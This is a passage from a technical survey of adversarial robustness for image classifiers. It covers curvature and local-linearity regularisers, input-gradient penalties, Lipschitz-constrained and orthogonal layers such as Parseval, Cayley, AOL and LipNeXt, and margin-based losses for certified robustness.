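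To describe the bending, they added a second-order term to the expansion. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and its largest eigenvalue, ν, is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction flips. For two classes and l2 changes, and assuming that the second-order expansion is accurate, the distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

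(‖g‖ / ν) × (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1).

A smaller gradient at the starting point hardly helps once the curvature is large. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the distance is 1 if the loss is linear, 0.5 if ν = 4 and 0.2 if ν = 40. Reducing the gradient's length to 0.1 would raise the distance to 10 for a linear loss, but only to 0.22 for ν = 40.

Their method, CURE, penalises curvature by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

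‖∇loss(x + h z) − ∇loss(x)‖²,

where ∇loss is the input gradient, z is a direction of length 1 along the signs of its entries, and h is a step size. One direction is enough because the loss tends to bend most along its own gradient. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after training on attacked images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The penalty takes two backward passes, whereas a strong attack takes around ten.

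After twenty epochs (passes over the training data) of CURE, an already trained ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 81.2% on clean images. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.7% and 79.4%. On a larger network, CURE reached 41.4% under PGD, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered CURE's result only to 41.1%, and an attack without gradients was less successful than PGD, so there was little sign of gradient masking. CURE's accuracy under PGD was about 4 to 7 percentage points lower than adversarial training's, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the robustness as comparable.

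Making the loss more linear helps, even though Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The two findings are compatible because a linear loss is fragile only when its slope is steep.

### Penalising the departure from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the failure of the linear prediction over the whole budget instead of the curvature near one point. Their measure is the largest error of the first-order expansion:

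γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · g |.

For any allowed change, the loss then moves by at most |δ · g| + γ. Unlike the bound of Wu and Li, this one is exact, because γ includes everything the linear term leaves out. In practice, though, the gradient search for the maximum may fall short of it.

Adversarial training with too few attack steps can make the loss so jagged that short attacks fail but stronger ones succeed, and a high γ is a sign of this. With one or two PGD steps per update, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a γ of around 10 and an accuracy of 0% under a strong attack. With four steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to 45.9%; with 16 steps, accuracy was 46.1%.

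Local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

loss(x) + λ × γ + μ × |δ* · g|,

where δ* is the change at which the linear prediction was most wrong. The last term keeps the slope small. Qin and colleagues showed that, for the usual loss, a small γ already limits the slope as long as the network gives the true class a reasonable probability and another approximation error stays small. With γ alone and just two search steps, LLR reached 44.5% on CIFAR-10, where two-step adversarial training had scored zero.

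In the full comparison on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the strongest attack targeted every wrong class in turn. Under this attack, LLR kept 52.8% accuracy, adversarial training 49.8% and CURE 45.5%, all on the same architecture. A published network trained with TRADES, a method that matches predictions on clean and attacked images, scored 52.6% in the same test, so LLR roughly equalled its best competitor.

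On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% on clean images, against 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware. The test used only the first 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. It also used a weaker attack than the CIFAR-10 test, because targeting all 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, LLR lost its advantage. Both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was lower, at 51.2% against 64.1%.

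Later work has used local linearity mainly to repair adversarial training with one-step attacks, which is fast but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes robust to the one-step attack and loses its robustness to PGD. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes several such repairs. FGSM-GA trains the network so that its input gradients at a clean image and at a randomly shifted copy point the same way. ELLE takes a point between two random neighbours of an image and penalises the gap between the loss there and the linear interpolation of the neighbours' losses. This penalty doesn't require input gradients.

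You and Lee's own method replaces the loss on an attacked image with an upper bound. Write s for the change in the scores caused by the attack, and p − y for the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). The bound is

loss(x) + s · (p − y) + ¼ × ‖s‖².

The middle term is approximately δ · g, the first-order rise in the loss, but computing it requires no second backward pass. The last term penalises any change in the scores, including those the middle term misses. You and Lee report that the new loss made existing one-step methods significantly more robust and the loss surface smoother.

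### The plain gradient penalty on ImageNet

These refinements suggested that the plain penalty was too weak for large images. But Finlay and Oberman (2019) had concluded in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* that gradient regularisation could compete with adversarial training on ImageNet at a fraction of the training time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues still judged that no earlier work had shown competitive results on ImageNet. Their own test used AutoAttack and provides much stronger evidence.

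They used the simplest version of the penalty, on clean images only:

0.8 × loss(x) + 1.2 × (ε / 0.225) × ‖g‖₁.

The network receives pixel values that have been divided by 0.225, so the first-order rise in the loss under an attack of size ε, here 4/255, is (ε / 0.225) × ‖g‖₁. The network started as a Swin-B already trained on ImageNet and was trained for 100 more epochs. The comparison network started from the same model and was trained with a leading recipe for adversarial training, using three PGD steps.

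| Training of Swin-B | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch and without using any attacked images. The narrow gaps between the two methods at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, because adversarial training at those budgets could have done better there than training at 4/255. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about 6 to 7 points. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

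Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet at 8/255. The penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. The adversarial baseline looks weak, however, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 79.4% clean accuracy. The penalty's eight-point lead on clean images may therefore disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

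### Why the activation function matters

The formula is nearly the same as in earlier work that had disappointing results. To find out what had changed, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU activations in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth curves of similar shape. They retrained the network briefly to recover from the swap, then trained copies of each version with both methods and tested them under AutoAttack at 4/255.

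| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU improved adversarial training by one point and the gradient penalty by 23 points. With ReLU, the network could not fit the penalised objective, and even its clean accuracy collapsed.

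The reason lies in the second backward pass. Take a single neuron that multiplies its input by 2, adds a bias and applies ReLU, and suppose the input to the ReLU is 0.5. The slope of the output is 2. It stays at 2 if the bias is lowered by 0.1, and jumps to zero once the bias has fallen by 0.5. The derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no information about the jump. With softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU, the slope is 1.245, and lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces it to 1.197. The penalty can then act on the bias as well as the weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note more generally that a ReLU network's gradient is not differentiable, so descent on a gradient penalty is not guaranteed to work.

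Other work had run into the same problem. Qin and colleagues used softplus because their theory needs a smooth loss. CURE works with ReLU because its finite step h can cross from one linear piece of the network to another. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) applies a related penalty to stop classifiers from relying on misleading features, and uses GeLU because the curvature term would be zero almost everywhere with ReLU.

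Smooth networks also needed suitable optimiser settings. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that performance crashed even in smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Unsuitable settings may have caused some of the earlier failures.

An activation may also be too smooth. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varied how sharply the activation bends in networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. It is only 0.5 for the standard SiLU and 0.25 for softplus. Each setting had a single training run, and the networks had no gradient penalty, so the best range with a penalty could be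 different.

### Checks for gradient masking

A method that shrinks gradients is an obvious suspect for masking. AutoAttack already guards against this to some extent, because some of its attacks do not rely on the gradient of the usual loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added further checks on the Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks increased their success by 0.02 points.
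- An extended version of AutoAttack, with more attacks and another loss, added 0.08 points.
- Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy, while the same attack computed on the penalised network itself left 54%. Masking would tend to produce the opposite order.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew to 32/255.

They also trained a Swin-B on one-step attacks for comparison. It overfitted catastrophically, at one point scoring 52% under the one-step attack but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. The penalised network never showed such a gap. Given this and the AutoAttack result, masking probably doesn't explain most of the robustness, although a stronger attack could still lower the figure.

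### The remaining gap to adversarial training

At clean images, the two robust Swin-B networks have similar gradient norms and curvature. The average l2 norm of the gradient is 0.31 in both, and the largest curvature averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. In the ordinary network, the gradient norm is 28.7 and the curvature is around a million. The penalty thus removed nearly all the curvature at these points, even though it doesn't target curvature.

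As an attack moves the input away from the clean image, the loss, its gradient and its curvature grow faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. Within the attack budget, the penalised network's loss departs from linearity more than twice as much on average. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to clean images, becoming flat exactly where the penalty was applied. This is a milder form of the weakness that CURE and LLR address.

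Moving the penalty to other points had a small effect. Ten extra epochs with the penalty applied to images with random noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. For the adversarially trained network, one extra epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

Other properties of the gradient also matter besides its size. In robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in ordinary networks it tends to be largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a likely class's score with the edges in the image, with no penalty on the gradient's size. Its accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% on clean images. When they aligned the gradient of the loss instead, training did not converge. When they aligned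 only the absolute values of the score gradient, the network learned gradients whose signs alternated rapidly from pixel to pixel, which matched the edges without making the network robust.

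## How can a network's weights limit its sensitivity?

Limiting a network's weights bounds its sensitivity at every input, whereas a gradient penalty flattens the function only around the points where training applies it. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Penalties on the weights push them towards this limit without guaranteeing it. Other methods enforce it through the design of each layer or at each training step. All these methods restrict what the network can compute, to a degree that depends on the activation function.

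### Penalising the largest stretch

A matrix stretches vectors by different factors along different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added half the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. For a layer W with spectral norm σ, this adds

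λ × σ × u vᵀ

to the gradient. Here v is the direction that W stretches most, u is the direction into which W turns it, and both have length 1. One round of power iteration per update keeps σ, u and v current.

The spectral penalty shrinks only a weight matrix's largest singular value, while ordinary weight decay shrinks all of them. For W = diag(2, 0.5), a 10% reduction gives diag(1.8, 0.45) under weight decay and diag(1.8, 0.5) under the spectral penalty. Yoshida and Miyato argue that a network with weight decay may therefore lose important information about the input.

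Their experiments measured accuracy on new images but included no attacks, so they did not test the penalty's effect on robustness. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images reached 88.5% with the spectral penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither. With batches of 64 the gains were smaller, and on CIFAR-100 weight decay did slightly better. The size of the input gradient on test images rose and fell with the gap between training and test accuracy, which made the penalty attractive for improving generalisation.

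### The Parseval penalty

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to bring all singular values to 1, not just to lower the largest. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal, which means that WᵀW is the identity matrix I. The penalty is the distance from that condition,

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. After each ordinary update, training takes one descent step on the penalty:

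W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step turns each singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four steps.

Cisse and colleagues also changed the skip connections to take a weighted average of a block's input and output, with learned weights that sum to one, instead of adding the two. If the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the average's constant is too, whereas a plain sum could have a constant of 2.

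Convolutional layers need a further correction. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Both papers rearrange the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, but the norm of that matrix can be smaller than the layer's norm because the kernel uses each pixel several times. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3 has a norm of 1 as a row of numbers, but it triples the values of a uniform image. Cisse and colleagues rescale the output to allow for this, but Yoshida and Miyato do not, so the norms they penalise cannot serve directly as a Lipschitz bound.

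On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Parseval penalty raised the accuracy of a wide residual network from 95.63% to 96.28%. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) also found a gain in clean accuracy, using another architecture and ten random seeds. Under a one-step attack that changed each image by 1% of its l2 length, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.62% to 81.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.62% to 55.41% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary network trained on one-step attacks did better, reaching 86.75% on CIFAR-10 and 56.71% on CIFAR-100.

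This was a weak test. The standard budget, a change of 8/255 in every pixel value, would be about 6% of a mid-grey image's length, compared with 1% in this test. Cisse and colleagues also used only the one-step attack, which can miss weaknesses that PGD finds. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) later attacked Parseval networks with 20 steps of PGD, again at a small budget, 0.01. The Parseval networks were more robust than ordinary ones, and attacks that did not use their gradients revealed no sign of gradient masking. The benefit therefore seems real at small budgets, but these experiments provide little evidence about the standard budget.

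### Why a penalty gives no exact bound

The classification loss can raise a singular value while the penalty lowers it. With β = 0.0003, which Cisse and colleagues used on CIFAR, one step on the penalty lowers a singular value of 1.5 by only about 0.0006. If the classification loss raises it by the same amount at every update, it stays at 1.5. Larger steps would hold the weights closer to the limit, but Brau and colleagues note that running the correction to convergence after every update takes too much computation.

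Layer norms slightly above 1 also compound across layers. Cisse and colleagues measured singular values close to 1, but a norm of 1.05 in each of 28 plain layers would give a product bound of 3.9 and cut the certified radius to about a quarter. One can still compute a valid bound after training, but it is not guaranteed to be small.

### Building the limit into the layer

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. For example, it turns diag(2, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.25), whose norm is 1. But a vector along the second axis now shrinks to a quarter of its length, and ten such layers would shrink it by a factor of about a million. If power iteration underestimates the norm, the divided matrix still has a norm above 1.

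Orthogonal layers avoid shrinking their inputs unnecessarily. If WᵀW = I, then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so the layer preserves the length of every input. A matrix with more columns than rows must map some directions to zero, but it can preserve lengths in the directions orthogonal to those.

To keep a layer orthogonal during training, the optimiser can adjust an unrestricted matrix θ, from which a fixed formula computes an orthogonal W. Gradients pass through the formula, so ordinary gradient descent works. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) used the Parseval step as the formula, with β = 0.5, and repeated it two or three times in every forward pass and at least 15 times at the end of training.

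The Cayley map needs no repetition. It first computes A = θ − θᵀ, a skew-symmetric matrix, whose diagonal is zero and whose mirrored entries have opposite signs. It then returns

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For example, let θ have rows (5, 1) and (0, 7).

1. A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).
2. I − A has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and I + A has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1).
3. The inverse of I + A has rows (½, −½) and (½, ½).
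4. The product W has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

This W is a quarter-turn rotation. It sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both vectors have length 5. Scaling up the 1 and −1 in A turns the vector further, but always by less than a half-turn. More generally, Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley map cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any direction.

The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns a skew-symmetric A into an orthogonal matrix. For the A above, it gives a rotation of one radian, or about 57 degrees. The exponential can produce a half-turn but not a reflection. In practice the series has to be truncated, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. In the example, keeping the first three terms would stretch every vector by 12%, and keeping five would shrink every vector by 0.6%.

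An almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) keeps the limit on sensitivity without requiring exact orthogonality. It computes θᵀθ, adds up the absolute entries in each row, and divides the matching column of θ by the square root of the sum. For θ = diag(2, 0.5), the sums are 4 and 0.25, so both columns end up with length 1 and the resulting weight matrix W is the identity. When the columns of θ are not perpendicular, W shrinks some directions. For example, a θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives a W with singular values of 1 and 0.41. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers nevertheless become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

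Block-reflector layers use

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

which reverses every direction that the columns of θ span and leaves the perpendicular ones alone. With the single column (1, 1), it sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3). The matrix to invert has only as many rows as θ has columns. θ needs fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square θ would always give −I.

A different approach constrains the whole network at once, which avoids the looseness of the product bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) rewrites the condition behind LipSDP so that a solver can enforce it during training. The solver's computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. A second version reduces this computation by splitting the condition into separate layers. The exact condition for a single layer involves only its squared spectral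 norm, so this version loses information about how layers interact.

### Convolutions in the kernel and in frequency space

A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is too large to orthogonalise directly. For a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

Some methods work on the kernel instead. AOL combines the kernel with itself, adds up absolute values as before and rescales each channel. The result is another small kernel, which the network can store after training and apply as an ordinary convolution. BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution by composing several small orthogonal pieces, and its kernel can be stored too. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the exponential series, with repeated convolutions in place of matrix powers. It computes the series again for every input, so each extra term adds a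 convolution even after training.

Other methods use a Fourier transform, which splits the image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution that wraps around the image's edges acts on each frequency separately. In one dimension, averaging each pixel with its neighbour leaves a constant signal unchanged but reduces an alternating signal of 1 and −1 to zero. With 64 channels, the action at each frequency is a 64 by 64 matrix of complex numbers. The convolution has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 exactly when every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. A formula such as the Cayley map can therefore make each matrix orthogonal. The equivalent kernel would be as large as the image, so the network multiplies in frequency space instead. Each layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

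| Layer | Form for convolutions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | Small kernel | Rescaling during training; an ordinary convolution afterwards |
| BCOP | Small kernel | Repeated orthogonalisation during training; an ordinary convolution afterwards |
| SOC | Series of convolutions | Several convolutions per layer, also after training |
| Cayley | Frequency space | A matrix inverse per frequency during training; Fourier transforms throughout |
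| Block reflector | Frequency space | A smaller inverse per frequency during training; Fourier transforms throughout |

### Updates that stay orthogonal

All these formulas add computation to every forward and backward pass in training. Manifold optimisation avoids this by storing an orthogonal matrix X and updating it only by rotations.

An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality. Suppose X = I, the gradient G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. The step gives rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0, 0.9), which shrinks some vectors by 19% and stretches others slightly. Manifold optimisation takes a different step:

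1. Compute XᵀG and keep only its skew-symmetric part, which is half the difference between the matrix and its transpose. Here that part has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).
2. Multiply it by minus the learning rate and take the matrix exponential. Here this gives a rotation of 0.1 radians.
3. Multiply X by that rotation.

The exponential normally takes a lot of computation, but Hu and colleagues noticed that large networks need small learning rates, so each rotation is small enough that a few terms of the series suffice. For a two-dimensional rotation of 0.01 radians, the first three terms change lengths by about one part in a billion. LipNeXt uses three to five terms, depending on the size of the step, and computes the full exponential only for large steps. An update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications.

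The remaining errors accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. It also steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back towards earlier ones. To do this, it returns to the old matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation, because averaging the old and new matrices can shrink vectors. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter-turn shrinks every vector by 29%.

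Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. In one dimension, a shift turns (a, b, c, d) into (d, a, b, c). It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length and has no weights to constrain. Later blocks can combine information from pixels farther apart. Because the shifts wrap around the edges, the network adds a learned value for each position to retain information about location.

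In LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues also argue that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions on a single channel that preserve length. This is true when the kernel is small compared with the image, but not in general. For example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length on a circular row of four pixels.

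LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. It scaled to two billion parameters and achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz networks. On the same hardware, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a block-reflector network with 86 million. Part of the difference comes from 16-bit arithmetic, which the block-reflector network can't use because it computes with complex numbers in frequency space, but LipNeXt can. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the bound holds then also depends on rounding errors throughout the computation.

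### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

Even with orthogonal weights, the activation function can shrink the gradient. Suppose the gradient reaching a layer during backpropagation is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the second neuron's ReLU is off. The gradient becomes (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6. No other layer can restore the lost length, because none can lengthen the gradient. The score then changes more slowly than the limit allows, so the margin and the certificate are smaller than they could be.

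Anil and colleagues studied networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear, so it cannot compute |x|. Huster and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about |x| for the l-infinity norm, and this theorem proves it for l2. In trained networks, Anil and colleagues saw the ReLUs stay on most of the time, which preserved the gradient but made the function nearly linear.

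Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, called MaxMin, the values (0.9, 0.2) become (0.2, 0.9). Sorting only rearranges the gradient's entries, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.6) and keeps its length of 1. A MaxMin network can compute |x| within the limit:

1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2).
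3. The last layer subtracts the first value from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1. LipNeXt's activation is closely related to MaxMin. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it did this to only half the channels, it would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after.

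Replacing ReLU helps more in some settings than in others. Anil and colleagues found that GroupSort consistently outperformed ReLU in their constrained networks. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) tested Parseval networks under 100 steps of PGD, and MaxMin was significantly more robust than ReLU to l-infinity attacks but only slightly more robust to l2 attacks. The networks in the l2 test had a Lipschitz limit of 100, not 1, which may have been loose enough that ReLU's loss of gradient norm mattered little.

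### Which functions can these networks represent?

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 obviously cannot compute a steeper function. The more useful question is whether it can approximate every function that respects the limit. Anil and colleagues answered it with a variant of a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Consider a family of functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a closed and bounded set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The family can approximate every such function as closely as desired if it meets two conditions:

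- for any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there;
- the larger of any two functions in the family, taken point by point, is also in the family, and so is the smaller.

The first condition lets one match the target at any two points, and the second lets one combine many such matches into a single function. GroupSort suits the second condition well because it outputs maxima and minima directly.

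The resulting theorem covers weights constrained in the l-infinity norm. In l2, running two networks side by side can exceed the limit. If each output can change by up to 1, the pair can change by up to √2 in l2, but only by 1 in l-infinity. Scaling the pair down to respect the limit would make their maximum less steep. The proof also allows any number of layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that no one had yet proved such a result for a fixed depth.

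Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, obtained an l2 theorem with ReLU by using residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

A general skip connection can raise the Lipschitz constant to 2, but here the second term is subtracted and uses the same matrix twice. With a single input, W = 1 and τ = 2, the slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − 2 = −1 where it is on. When b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, which an ordinary constrained ReLU network cannot compute. Because the layer has a skip connection, the theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply to it.

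The same kind of layer can sort two numbers, f and g. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer adds ReLU(g − f) to f and subtracts it from g, so (0.2, 0.9) becomes (0.9, 0.2). Residual ReLU layers can therefore produce the maxima and minima that the proof needs.

Murari and colleagues' first theorem allows any width and depth. It leaves the first weight matrix unconstrained and excludes networks whose overall Lipschitz constant exceeds 1, a condition that is hard to enforce in training. Their second theorem removes this difficulty by adding norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers. A fixed width is then enough, and each layer has a simple constraint. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the right weights.

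Both theorems concern networks with a single output, whereas a classifier outputs a score for every class. Murari and colleagues extend the first result to several outputs, although Brau and colleagues still describe the general case as unknown.

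## How accurate are networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound?

On CIFAR-10, the best network with a built-in Lipschitz bound classifies 85.0% of test images correctly and has a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 73.2% at an l2 radius of 36/255. With extra computer-generated training images, a larger version reaches 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% CRA. On ImageNet, which is much harder, the best figures are 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% CRA, while an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly. These results depend on the training loss as well as the layers, because the certified radius depends partly on the margin, which the loss has to widen.

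### Losses that widen the margin

For a network with L = 1, a certified radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) requires a margin of 0.2. An image with a margin of 0.02 is still correctly classified, but its certified radius is only 0.014. Brau and colleagues warn that a bounded network trained without regard to margins may give valid certificates with radii close to zero.

The simplest remedy is a hinge loss, which equals √2 × L × ε minus the margin, or zero if that is negative. It penalises every image that the network does not yet certify at radius ε. Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, builds the same requirement into the usual loss:

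1. Compute the scores and an upper bound on L.
2. Add √2 × c × L to every score except the true class's, where c is the desired radius.
3. Compute the usual loss from the altered scores.

Suppose the true class scores 3.0, the runner-up scores 1.6 and c is 0.5. If L = 1, the runner-up's score rises to 2.31 and the true class stays ahead. If L = 2, it rises to 3.01, and the image counts as misclassified in the loss. Training can correct this by widening the margin or lowering L. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but cannot tell the classes apart.

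Tsuzuku and colleagues tested Lipschitz-margin training on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with a 16-layer residual network. Under an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5, the network kept 55.1% accuracy, compared with between 17.9% and 21.0% for networks trained with weight decay, the Parseval penalty or the spectral norm penalty. One reason for this difference is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel and can undo a penalty on the weights. Lipschitz-margin training includes this rescaling in L. Clean accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. The guarantee was still far smaller than the measured robustness, with a median certified radius of about 0.03.

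### An extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned the certificate into an additional class. Their network, GloRo, abstains when it cannot certify its prediction. Let j be the predicted class, and let K_i and K_j bound how fast the scores of classes i and j can change. The score for abstaining is

the largest value, over rivals i, of score_i + (K_i + K_j) × ε.

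If the predicted class scores higher than the abstaining score, no other class can score higher than it within a distance of ε from the input. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and both Lipschitz bounds equal to 1, the abstaining score is 2.6 for ε = 0.5, so the network certifies its prediction. For ε = 0.8 it is 3.2, so the network abstains. A tighter version bounds the difference between the two scores directly.

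Training uses the ordinary loss with an extra class that is never the correct answer. The loss therefore penalises both wrong predictions and correct predictions that lack a certificate.

Leino and colleagues also answered the objection that a global Lipschitz constant is too coarse for classification. They proved that if a local constant certifies a finite set of points at radius ε, another function certifies the same points with its global constant. Certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels. The decision boundary can therefore lie midway between neighbouring points of different classes, and the score can grow at a constant rate with distance from it. Every certified point is then more than ε from the boundary, and the slope is the same everywhere, so the local and global constants are equal.

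The proof does not show that training will find such a function, or that the computed bound will be close to the function's true Lipschitz constant. In practice, GloRo reached a CRA of 63% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, several points above earlier methods.

Brau and colleagues describe two later losses that apply the margin requirement more selectively. EMMA, the loss used to train LipNeXt, adjusts the required margin for each image according to its runner-up class. For a photograph of a cat, it can require a large margin over "dog", a close competitor, without requiring the same margin over "lorry". The logit-annealing loss, introduced with the block-reflector network BRONet, puts less weight on images whose margin already comfortably exceeds the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

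### How temperature trades accuracy for robustness

Many bounded networks train with a loss that has two adjustable numbers, an offset m and a temperature t:

t × cross-entropy of softmax((scores − m × y) / t),

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The offset demands a minimum margin, as in Lipschitz-margin training. The temperature determines how quickly the loss flattens out as the margin grows.

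In a two-class network with L = 1, no offset and a margin of 0.05, the probability of the true class is only 0.51 at temperature t = 1, so training continues to push the margin wider. At t = 1/128, the scaled margin is 6.4 and the probability is 0.998, so the loss is almost zero although the certified radius is only 0.035. A low temperature therefore lets the network classify more images correctly by small margins, while a high temperature favours wide margins.

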